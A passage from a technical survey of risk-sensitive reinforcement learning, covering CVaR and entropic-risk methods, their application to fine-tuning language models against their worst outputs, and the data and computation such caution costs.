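- If it always gambles, it returns 0 in 25% of episodes and 100 in the rest. Its static CVaR is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 100) / 0.4 = 37.5.

Gambling is therefore better. But an agent following the recipe takes the 10 points, because at the moment of choice the worst 40% of the gamble's outcomes are all 0. The recipe applies α = 0.4 afresh to the remaining rewards, without counting the half of the episodes that have already ended well.

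To compare the recipe with nested CVaR, suppose instead that the agent chooses at the start between a certain 10 points and the same two-stage lottery. Nested CVaR values the second stage at 0, and therefore the first stage at 0 too, so an agent using it takes the certain 10. An agent using the recipe compares the whole distributions and takes the lottery, which has a CVaR of 37.5.

Lim and Malik's fix uses a threshold that changes with each reward, as in Bäuerle and Ott's augmented state. The threshold starts at the α-quantile of the predicted return, and the agent picks the action whose return falls short of it by the least on average. In the first example, the threshold is 100 when the agent chooses. The gamble falls short by 50 points on average and the certain 10 falls short by 90, so the agent correctly gambles.

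The network still learns only one distribution for each state and action, regardless of the threshold. This is enough only if a policy that ignores past rewards achieves the best CVaR, as *Beyond CVaR* (2025) also points out. Even then, Lim and Malik prove only that their updates can leave the right distributions unchanged, not that training will reach them. They report better CVaR on synthetic and real data, and on some simple problems their method also found policies that depend on past rewards.

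Greenberg and colleagues had less success with distributional agents in their guarded maze. An agent that followed the recipe in both training and testing had an average return and a CVaR of −32, the same as the standard CVaR gradient. A risk-neutral agent that switched to CVaR only after training had a CVaR of −39. Learning the whole distribution did not prevent blindness to success, because the agent still judged actions by their lowest returns.

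Luo and colleagues found that neither the recipe nor Lim and Malik's repair produced a reasonable policy on the moon-landing task at α = 0.1, and that both generally did poorly on the simulated robots. However, they describe the repair's threshold as starting at the CVaR instead of the quantile, so they may not have tested exactly the same method.

### Limiting the tail of a separate safety cost

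The methods described so far combine reward and harm in one return. *WCSAC* (Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) keeps them separate. The agent maximises its average reward, but the CVaR of its safety cost must stay within a limit d. Because higher costs are worse, CVaR here is the average cost over the α fraction of cases with the highest costs.

They illustrate the need for this with an agent that can move or stay still at each of two steps. Each move earns 1 point of reward and adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit. But in 81% of episodes it moves twice, for a cost of 2. A limit of 1.95 on the CVaR at α = 0.1 would allow two moves in at most 9.5% of episodes. In general, if the CVaR at level α is within the limit, the chance of exceeding the limit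 is below α.

The algorithm builds on Soft Actor-Critic, a popular method for continuous control that reuses stored experience and rewards some randomness in the policy. Besides the usual value network, it trains two networks that predict the mean and variance of the future safety cost. It then treats the cost as normally distributed, which gives a simple formula:

CVaR = mean + k × standard deviation

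The factor k depends only on α and is 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. The policy maximises reward minus a weight times this CVaR. The algorithm raises the weight when the CVaR is above the limit and lowers it when the CVaR is below, so the designer sets the limit and the risk level but not the weight.

The normal approximation is inaccurate when harm is rare and severe. Suppose an accident costs 100 and happens in 1% of episodes, with no cost otherwise. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 9.95. At α = 0.1 the formula gives a CVaR of 18.5 when the true value is 10, so the agent would be too cautious. At α = 0.01 it gives 27.5 when the true value is 100, so a designer who lowers α to guard against the accident would greatly underestimate the CVaR.

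Yang and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and safety costs. They report that it controlled risk better than methods that limit the average cost, and adapted better to stricter safety requirements. Like most changes of criterion, the limit doesn't keep the agent safe while it is learning.

All the robots in these tests were simulated. Good results in a simulator with artificial reward noise are weak evidence about a physical robot, whose rare failures may have causes that the simulator leaves out. Greenberg and colleagues cite one application closer to practice, a distributional method for grasping objects with a camera-guided robot, which Cristian Bodnar and colleagues presented in 2020.

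### Which method suits which task

The choice depends mainly on what the designer can control and how the task represents harm:

| Setting | Method to try first | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes are cheap and bad returns vary in size | Standard CVaR gradient | Can stop learning if the worst returns are equal |
| A simulator lets the designer vary the dangerous conditions | CeSoR | Someone has to know which conditions to vary |
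| Caution matters in only a few states | Mixture with a risk-neutral policy | Little evidence for other kinds of task |
| The designer can't control the environment | Quantile term | No proof that the quantile updates converge |
| Harm has its own measure and an agreed limit | Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic | Can badly underestimate rare, severe harm |

The standard gradient is worth trying first because it is simple, and a designer can detect its worst fault by checking whether the lowest returns in each batch are identical. For an existing distributional agent, Lim and Malik's threshold has a sounder basis than choosing the action with the highest CVaR, but its mixed results make it hard to recommend over the policy-gradient methods.

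No experiment has compared all of these methods. Luo and Delage left out CeSoR because it needs control over the environment, and they left out Lim and Malik's method because it had done poorly in the earlier tests. Muni and colleagues point out that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies that ignore past rewards, which rules out the best plan in tasks like the two-stage game in the section on static and nested risk.

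## Fine-tuning language models against their worst outputs

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is a whole response. CVaR gradients therefore apply to language models with few changes.

### How people's preferences become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages:

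1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of the kind of text they want.
2. The model writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and people choose the better response in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r, so that the chance of people preferring y to y′ is close to 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

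If π₀ is the model at the start of the third stage, the return for response y to prompt x is

G = r(x, y) − τ ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF normally maximises the average of G, so many polite responses can make up for an abusive one. There is no bad luck in the environment here, because adding a token to a text always works. All the chance comes from which prompts arrive and how the model samples its tokens.

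### Learning from the lowest-scoring responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to the third stage. Their algorithm samples a batch of prompts, generates a response to each, and updates the model using only the responses with the lowest returns. They gradually lowered the risk level from 1 to α during training, following Greenberg and colleagues. They first fine-tuned the model on positive or non-toxic text so that it would already produce some good responses to learn from.

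Chaudhary and colleagues run PPO on the selected responses and train its value network on the same selection. A response in the tail can therefore become more likely if it did better than the value network predicted. This differs from the exact CVaR gradient, which can only make the worst responses less likely.

They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and on the larger GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The model had to complete film reviews positively, or complete comments and web text without toxicity. The table gives the average score of the completions for the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher is better:

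| Task and model | Untrained | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 figures for both kinds of RLHF are averages over three runs. The gap between the two is only about twice its standard error for film reviews, but at least five times its standard error on both toxicity tasks. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered 70% of the training data.

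Risk-averse training made the model slightly less fluent. Chaudhary and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a fixed sample of ordinary text. On film reviews, perplexity was 44.3 with ordinary RLHF and 47.4 with the risk-averse version.

Both these tests and the training target hard prompts more than rare bad responses. Suppose a batch contains ten responses to a friendly prompt, nine scoring 5 and one scoring 0, and ten responses to a hostile prompt, all scoring between −3 and −1. At α = 0.5, the tail consists of the ten responses to the hostile prompt. The poor response to the friendly prompt has no effect on the training, although it may be the kind of failure developers most want to prevent.

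### One model with an adjustable level of caution

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, Zixuan Liu and colleagues take the tail separately for each prompt. They also train a single model that receives α as an input, so that its operator can change the level of caution without retraining. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw eight prompts, and for each one a risk level from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
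2. Write 32 responses to each prompt at its level, and calculate their returns.
3. Use a small network to predict a threshold c for that prompt and level, and give each response the value c − max(c − G, 0)/α.
4. Make responses with higher values more likely. Raise the threshold if less than a fraction α of the responses fall below it, and lower it if more do.

This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a learned threshold. Unlike a method that discards everything above the tail, it uses every response.

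Liu and colleagues compared three ways of giving the model the risk level. Describing it in the prompt gave the weakest control. Adjusting the network's final layer worked better, and adjusting its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, worked slightly better still. The attention version leaves the original weights unchanged and learns five sets of small adjustments, which a tiny extra network mixes according to α. This version adds about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

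The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, on three tasks: positive film reviews, non-toxic web text, and safe answers to prompts that cover 19 categories of harm. For each test prompt the model wrote 64 responses, and Liu and colleagues averaged the lowest-scoring fraction. They compared the adjustable model with separate models trained by Chaudhary and colleagues' method at one fixed level each:

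| Task | Responses averaged | Untrained | Fixed at α = 0.1 | Fixed at α = 0.9 | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | Worst 20% | −0.460 | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Toxicity | Worst 80% | −0.400 | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |
| Harmfulness | Worst 20% | −2.83 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
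| Harmfulness | Worst 80% | −2.38 | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |

Higher scores are better. On film reviews, training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the score on the worst 20% of completions from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score on the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. On the other two tasks, the more cautious training, at α = 0.1, scored higher on both measures. The adjustable model, with α set to 0.2 or 0.8 to match the test, did about as well as the better fixed model in every row, although its training had not included either value.

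However, some of these figures contradict each other. A film-review score is the probability that a classifier gives to positive sentiment, so no completion can score above 1. If the worst 20% average 0.29, the worst 80% can average at most (0.29 + 3 × 1)/4 = 0.82, yet the table gives 0.89 for the same model. Averaging over prompts and training runs doesn't change that limit. Either at least one of the two numbers is wrong or they come from different test conditions. How much caution appears to hurt performance on film reviews depends on these numbers.

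The film-review results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 0.25 across five runs for the fixed-level models. A further test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is more than 100 times as large as Pythia-70M, but all 20 of its scores for the fixed-level models are exactly 0.11 or 0.12 higher than the corresponding Pythia-70M scores. Separately trained models of such different sizes are unlikely to differ so evenly, so I wouldn't count these scores as independent confirmation. The effect on the worst responses is in the same direction as in Chaudhary and colleagues' results, but its size remains uncertain.

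An adjustable risk level also creates a new way to misuse a model, because someone could raise α to make it less risk-averse. Liu and colleagues recommend that operators of high-stakes systems restrict α to a tested range and log the levels people choose. They don't settle how to choose the level.

### Why a fully trained model might ignore the risk level

There is a theoretical reason to expect smaller effects from α in larger, better-trained models. Both methods apply CVaR to G, which includes the penalty for moving away from π₀. If the model could represent any distribution of responses, the same policy would be best at every risk level:

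1. For each prompt, the policy with the highest average G is π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Under π*, ln(π*/π₀) equals r/τ − ln Z. Substituting this into the definition of G gives τ ln Z for every response.
3. A return that never varies has a CVaR equal to its average. No policy's CVaR can exceed its own average, and no policy has a higher average than π*, so π* also has the best CVaR at every α.

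Suppose a model starts with two equally likely responses, a good one with a score of 1 and a bad one with a score of 0, and τ = 1. Under π*, the good response has a probability of 73%. Its return is 1 − ln(0.73/0.5) and the bad response's return is 0 − ln(0.27/0.5), both of which equal 0.62. The penalty exactly cancels the difference in scores, so the returns have no bad tail left to improve, even though the model still gives the bad response 27% of the time.

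Taking the tail over a mixture of prompts leads to the same conclusion, since π* is the best policy for each prompt. So any differences between risk levels must come from training that falls short of π*. For example, a small network can't do equally well on every prompt, and a low α makes it concentrate on the hard ones. Imperfect training may also be why Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse models beat ordinary RLHF on average as well as on the worst prompts, since no model could have beaten ordinary RLHF on average if it had fully maximised the average.

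A developer who wants α to affect even a fully trained model should apply CVaR to the score r alone and subtract the penalty separately.

### When bad outputs become too rare to sample

A more immediate problem with training on the tail is that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it during training. If one response in 10,000 is bad, a batch of 256 responses contains a bad one about 2.5% of the time. Once the rate has fallen to one in a million, that happens about once in 3,900 batches. The worst tenth of each batch then consists almost entirely of mediocre responses, and the probability of the rare failures hardly changes. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts would still produce about a thousand bad responses.

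Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, tackle this by training a second language model to find bad responses. Their method, RePULSe, defines a target distribution that favours low scores:

σ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp(−βr(x, y))

A response is likely under σ if it scores badly and the main model is still fairly likely to write it. Suppose a bad response scores −5 and has a probability of one in 10,000 under the main model, and all other responses score 5. With β = 1, the bad response makes up about 69% of the target distribution.

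Nobody can sample from σ directly, so the second model learns to imitate it. Zhao and colleagues use a training objective that rewards covering many kinds of bad response, since the main model would not be trained against any kind the second model missed. The algorithm then weights each sample by the ratio of σ to the second model's probability, which corrects for imperfect imitation. At every step, it trains the main model in the ordinary way on that model's own responses and also makes the bad responses found by the second model less likely.

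The target σ is the distribution that the imaginary adversary behind entropic risk would choose. The gradient of the entropic risk is −1/β times the average of ∇ ln π(y | x) under σ, which is the direction of RePULSe's extra update. With perfect samples from σ, RePULSe would therefore maximise the average score plus a multiple of the entropic risk. Its method of obtaining those samples is new.

In the first test, a small model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the probability of a bad completion could be calculated exactly. A completion counted as bad if it contained any word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary methods reduced the probability of a bad completion quickly at first, but then barely reduced it further. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

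Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. For a given average return, models trained with RePULSe generally produced fewer responses below a very low score, especially where such responses were already rare. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack by adding automatically generated strings of tokens to the prompt, though that test used only ten prompts.

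RePULSe needs a set of samples from each model at every step, which roughly doubles the computing time per step. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still did better when the main model had nearly stopped improving. With a weaker penalty for moving away from π₀, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell well behind ordinary methods.

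The method may also work less well on a model that is already safe, because the second model would have few bad responses to learn from. If it did work on a capable model, the developers would have a second model trained to be harmful, which someone could steal or leak.

### Seeking risk to solve harder problems

Some researchers instead want language models to seek risk. When a model works on a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer, so a model that is right once in 32 attempts is more useful than one that is always wrong. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k for large k, because the model settles on a few familiar approaches.

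Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train with the entropic risk measure and a negative β, which makes the agent risk-seeking. They modify GRPO, a common method that samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. In their version, RS-GRPO, an attempt with reward r has the weight

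(1/|β|) × [ exp(|β|r) / (group average of exp(|β|r)) − 1 ]

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each group has 16 attempts. Adding up the absolute weights shows how strongly the algorithm learns from each problem:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking, \|β\| = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The risk-seeking version learns more from a problem the model rarely solves and less from one it nearly always solves. If all 16 attempts fail, neither version learns anything from the problem.

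In a toy test with 100 possible actions, Jiang and colleagues started the agent close to an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. The risk-neutral agent stayed there, but agents with |β| of 4 or more found the best action. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% on pass@32 and 28.6% on pass@1 after training with RS-GRPO, compared with 45.3% and 26.6% after training with GRPO on the same problems. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@32 was 42.0% with RS-GRPO and 37.5% with GRPO, while pass@1 was almost the same.

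Two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, still solved fewer problems at large k after this training than before any reinforcement learning. Risk-seeking training also reduced reliability. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8% of problems moved from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved, and 3% moved the other way. But 3% moved from always solved to usually solved, and only 1% moved from usually to always.

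Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report success with the reverse approach in *RiskPO*. They put one attempt at each of five problems into a bundle and score the bundle from 0 to 5. The worst 20% of bundles receive extra weight, the next 60% normal weight and the best 20% none. After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.7% on six hard mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% after GRPO. Giving the extra weight to the best bundles instead sharply reduced the variety of the model's responses. On an easier benchmark, the model trained this way improved from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse one reached 56%.

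These results are compatible because the two methods measure risk over different distributions. RS-GRPO gives more weight to the best attempts at a single problem, which matters most when correct attempts are rare. RiskPO gives more weight to the worst bundles of problems, which tend to contain the hard ones. Both therefore emphasise hard problems, even though RS-GRPO is risk-seeking and RiskPO is risk-averse. The risk-seeking version of RiskPO that Ren and colleagues tested favours bundles of easy problems, so it isn't equivalent to RS-GRPO. Similarly, making RS-GRPO risk-averse by reversing the sign of β would concentrate learning on problems the model already solves most of the time.

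Bundling also seems to matter at least as much as the tail measure. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.3% with bundling but 65.8% without it, which is slightly below GRPO's 66.6%.

### When the reward model is wrong about the tail

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but no such check exists for most harmful or misleading text. RLHF identifies the worst responses by their low reward model scores, and these may not be the most harmful responses.

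An example from Chaudhary and colleagues shows the problem. A film review calls the film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at the words "The acting". The risk-averse model continues the text by describing the acting as fantastic and the film as worth watching over and over. This continuation makes the review incoherent, but the sentiment classifier scores it at 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the one from ordinary RLHF.

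The reward model can also give harmless responses very low scores. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the reward model gives a very low score to every harmful response and to 2% of harmless ones. About 95% of the very low scores are false alarms. Training at α = 0.02 would mostly teach the language model to avoid harmless responses, such as frank medical advice that resembles something offensive. And if the reward model gives a harmful response a high score, that response never enters the tail, so lowering α cannot help.

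CVaR can also magnify errors in the reward model's scores by a factor of up to 1/α. If the reward model is wrong by 1 point on 1% of responses, the average score is off by 0.01 points. If those responses are all among the worst 5%, CVaR at α = 0.05 is off by 0.2 points.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse what happens when someone deliberately falsifies the human feedback. In their model, an agent runs K episodes and receives one comparison after each, between the latest episode and a fixed reference. An attacker can reverse up to C of the answers. Ni and Lai bound the agent's regret, which is the total CVaR it loses over all the episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, the bound grows as

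√(K/α) + C/α

The left-hand term is the loss from learning with honest answers, and the right-hand term is the damage from false ones. With 10,000 episodes and 100 false answers, the terms are equal at α = 1, but at α = 0.01 the right-hand term is ten times as large as the left. The terms give an upper limit, so the real damage may be smaller, but they suggest that a more cautious agent needs more trustworthy feedback.

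The algorithm limits the damage from false answers by giving less weight to comparisons that involve features the agent knows little about, where one false answer could change the estimated reward a lot. It sets each weight before it sees the answer, so an attacker can't use that answer to influence the weight. In simulations of four kinds of attack, it consistently had lower regret than a version without the weights. However, the analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent knows an upper limit on the number of false answers, neither of which is realistic for a large language model.

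A simpler defence is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, much as a robust MDP uses the worst plausible model of the world. If three reward models give a harmful response scores of 4, 5 and −3, the language model is trained on the −3. This catches more harmful responses but also penalizes more harmless ones. If each of five reward models wrongly gives very low scores to 2% of harmless responses, independently of the others, the lowest score is wrong for 9.6% of them. And if all five were trained on judgments from people who overlooked the same kind of harm, they could all give high scores to responses that cause it.

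## What caution costs in data and computation

An agent trained to improve its worst 1% of episodes (α = 0.01) has only 10 relevant episodes in every 1,000, far fewer than a risk-neutral agent. Some risk criteria also make the best policy harder to compute, even when the probabilities are known.

### How few episodes the tail contains

Suppose each episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that lowers the return by 10,000 points. This risk lowers the average return by 1 point and CVaR at α = 0.01 by 100 points. A CVaR estimate from 10,000 episodes misses the 100-point drop if no disaster happens (37% of the time), is about right if one happens (another 37%), and overstates the drop by 100 points or more if two or more happen.

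Route A from the earlier comparison, which returns −100 with probability 1% and 10 otherwise, shows how the error grows as α shrinks:

| α | True CVaR | Standard error with 1,000 episodes | Episodes for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 8.9 | 0.35 | 120 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 3.5 | 12,000 |
| 0.02 | −45 | 17.3 | 300,000 |

The error is inversely proportional to α here because the same crashes count for more when the tail is smaller. The error can't keep growing indefinitely as α shrinks, and an argument in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) gives a general limit. The argument scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the fact that CVaR is the highest value of c − (average shortfall below c)/α over all values of c.

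1. A threshold of c = 0 scores 0, because no return is below 0. The best threshold must score at least as much, so its average shortfall is at most α.
2. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no greater than its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is at most α too.
3. The average shortfall over N episodes therefore has a standard error of at most √(α/N). Dividing by α gives 1/√(αN) for CVaR.

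About αN of N episodes fall in the tail, so 1,000 episodes at α = 0.01 leave about 10 for estimating the tail average. The standard error of that estimate can be as large as 1/√10 of the range of returns, or about a third. For the average over all episodes, the standard error is at most about 1.6% of the range.

### Regret and sample complexity

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to choose what to try. Theorists measure the cost of its mistakes by regret. If V* is the best achievable value of the chosen risk measure and V(πₖ) is the value of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

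Regret(K) = Σ [ V* − V(πₖ) ], summed over k = 1, …, K

A regret of C√K over K episodes means an average loss of C/√K per episode, so reducing the average loss to ε takes about (C/ε)² episodes. Doubling C quadruples the data needed. A related measure, sample complexity, is the amount of data an algorithm needs to find, with a chosen probability, a policy within ε of the best.

An upper bound limits how badly a particular algorithm can do. A lower bound means that every algorithm does at least that badly on some problem, though it may do much better on others. The bounds below are for tabular problems with S states and A actions, and most are for episodes of H steps. They leave out constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise.

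### Entropic risk and its exponential cost

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, entropic risk lies between 0 and H, just like the average return. Yet learning to maximise it can be far harder. In 2020 Yingjie Fei, Zhuoran Yang and others published *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with two papers discussed earlier. They proved that the regret of any algorithm is, on some problems, at least of the order of

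((e^(βH/2) − 1)/β) × √(KH)

Their own algorithms had a much worse guarantee, with an extra factor of about e^(βH²). For β = 0.1 and H = 100, this factor is about 10⁴³⁴. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it came from the method of proof and from exploration bonuses that were too large. (An exploration bonus raises the estimated value of rarely tried actions so that the agent tries them.) The old proof let an error grow by a factor of up to e^(βH) at each of the H steps. The new one tracks errors in the exponentials of the values, and the new bonuses shrink towards the end of the episode. For a version of Q-learning, the bound became

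((e^(βH) − 1)/(βH)) × √(H³SAK)

The remaining exponential comes from the risk measure. Suppose β = 0.1 and an action leads to a return of 100 points, or 0 if it fails. A failure rate of e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, lowers the average return by 0.005 points but the entropic risk by 6.9. An agent has to try the action tens of thousands of times to distinguish it from one that never fails.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, built their lower bound from problems with rare failures of this kind. They found that the exponent depends on G_max, the largest return possible in one episode, which may be much smaller than H. A 1,000-step task that pays 1 point on arrival has a G_max of 1. With x = βG_max and a small ε, the number of episodes needed is at least proportional to

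SAH (eˣ − 1)² / (eˣ β² ε²)

and their algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by the limit as β approaches 0 gives the cost relative to a risk-neutral agent:

| βG_max | Episodes needed, relative to risk-neutral |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 220 |
| 20 | 1.2 million |

Mild caution therefore requires little extra data, while extreme caution can require an impractical amount. The returns in the three-route comparison span 110 points. The agent abandons Route A at β = 0.013, where x is about 1.4 and it needs under 20% more data than a risk-neutral agent. At β = 0.1, x is 11 and it needs about 500 times as much data as a risk-neutral agent.

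Having a simulator doesn't remove the exponential data requirement. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, studied nested entropic risk with a simulator that can start from any state and action. They reduced the exponential factor in the best known guarantee from e^(2β/(1−γ)) to e^(β/(1−γ)), which matches the lower bound. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the factor falls from 485 million to 22,000. Such a simulator produces rare outcomes only at their natural rate, so the lower bound doesn't apply to methods such as CeSoR that deliberately make dangerous conditions more common. For agents that learn from a fixed dataset, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) proves that an exponential data requirement is also unavoidable in the worst case.

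Some problems can be much easier. *Cascaded Gaps* (2022) gives bounds that depend on how much more valuable the best actions are than the others. Under suitable conditions, these bounds are exponentially better.

### Static CVaR costs a factor of 1/α

Static CVaR is much less demanding. In 2023 Kaiwen Wang, Nathan Kallus and Wen Sun analysed CVaR-UCBVI, an algorithm that works on Bäuerle and Ott's augmented state. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the average shortfall for every state and remaining threshold. Before each episode, it picks the starting threshold with the best optimistic score, then follows the matching policy.

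For returns between 0 and 1, Chen's summary of the results of Wang, Kallus and Sun states that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about √(SAK/α). Wang, Kallus and Sun proved that their algorithm achieves √(SAK)/α in general, and √(SAK/α) if the probability density of the returns never falls below some positive minimum. To guarantee the same average regret per episode at α = 0.01 as at α = 1, the algorithm needs 10,000 times as many episodes under the first bound and 100 times as many under the second.

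The density condition excludes every task with a finite number of possible returns, such as the delivery robot's task, where the return is 8, 6 or −100. In August 2026 Chen proved the better rate for the same algorithm without the condition. The proof applies the argument about the variance of the shortfall to the threshold the algorithm picks. It doesn't require an accurate estimate of the α-quantile, which is difficult to get when many episodes have exactly the same return.

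Chen's full bound is

√(SAK/α) + (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/α

so the better rate applies only once K is large enough for the first term to dominate. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.01, this takes about 40 billion episodes, even without the constants. The result also assumes that the agent already knows the distribution of rewards for each action and has to learn only the transitions.

Risk-sensitive training also takes more computation, because the thresholds have to lie on a grid. A grid spacing of η can add up to Hη/α to the regret in each episode. To keep this to 0.01 with H = 100 and α = 0.01, the grid needs a million thresholds.

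### Reusing ordinary learning algorithms

In 2025 Wang, Kallus and Sun, with Dawen Liang, extended the approach to a class of risk measures called optimised certainty equivalents. They have the form

max over c of { c + E[u(G − c)] }

where u is a utility function. Different choices of u give different measures:

- u(x) = min(x/α, 0) gives CVaR.
- u(x) = (1 − exp(−βx))/β gives entropic risk.
- u(x) = x − λx² gives the average minus λ times the variance.

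For a fixed c, the agent only has to maximise an average on the augmented state, so an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm can learn the policy. This algorithm must have a known regret bound and provide an optimistic value for every c. Before each episode, the method picks the c with the highest optimistic total.

For CVaR, the regret is then at most 1/α times that of the ordinary algorithm. Chen shows that the sharper 1/√α rate also holds here without the density condition, if the ordinary algorithm's regret bound shrinks when returns vary less. The factor 1/α is the largest size u can reach for returns between 0 and 1. For entropic risk, u can reach (e^β − 1)/β for returns in the same range, so one would expect regret to grow exponentially with β again.

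### Nested CVaR and the worst path

Nested CVaR is easier to plan with than static CVaR, because it needs no augmented state. Each backup only has to sort the possible next states by value. But it can be much harder to learn. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* proves a regret bound of

min( 1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1)) ) × HS√(KHA)/α

Here w is the smallest probability of visiting any state at any step, counting only policies that can reach that state.

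The first factor arises because nested CVaR can give full weight to a state that the agent reaches only through bad luck at every step. Such a run can have a probability as low as α^(H−1), and the agent has to experience it to learn what follows. With α = 0.1 and H = 10, the factor is about 32,000. If every reachable state has a probability of at least one in a million, the factor is at most 1,000. The dependence on w also appears in the paper's lower bound, so no algorithm can remove it entirely.

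For the worst-case criterion, the same paper gives an algorithm whose regret stops growing after a finite number of episodes, even though this criterion is the limit of nested CVaR as α approaches 0 and so might seem harder still. The agent only needs to know which outcomes are possible, so it makes no more mistakes once it has seen the ones that matter. That can still take a long time if one of those outcomes is rare, since an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 tries on average to appear.

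As with Heger's algorithm, the agent can't determine when it has finished, because it can calculate a margin of error for an average but not for a minimum. The paper therefore leaves open how to decide when the worst-case policy is good enough to use.

### Why the mean-variance problem is hard

Planning for both mean and variance is hard even when the agent knows every probability. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether an MDP with a fixed number of steps has a policy whose return has a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. Planning is also NP-hard for robust MDPs with non-rectangular uncertainty sets.

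Their proof uses a familiar puzzle, which is to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. Take the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and build a decision problem from it:

1. With probability one half, the episode ends at once with a return of 0.
2. Otherwise the agent passes through five states, one for each number. In each state it chooses to gain or lose that number of points.
3. The variance is zero only if the return is always 0, so the gains must exactly cancel the losses.

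Gaining 7 and 8 and losing 4, 5 and 6 does this and also solves the puzzle. An efficient method for finding zero-variance policies would therefore solve every such puzzle efficiently, which no known algorithm can do.

The difficulty depends on the size of the rewards. If rewards are whole numbers between −100 and 100 and an episode has 50 steps, the running total has only 10,001 possible values. A program can add this total to the state and use linear programming to check whether some policy has a given average and at most a given variance. With 20-digit rewards, there would be far too many possible totals for this method. If policies must ignore the running total, the problem remains NP-hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

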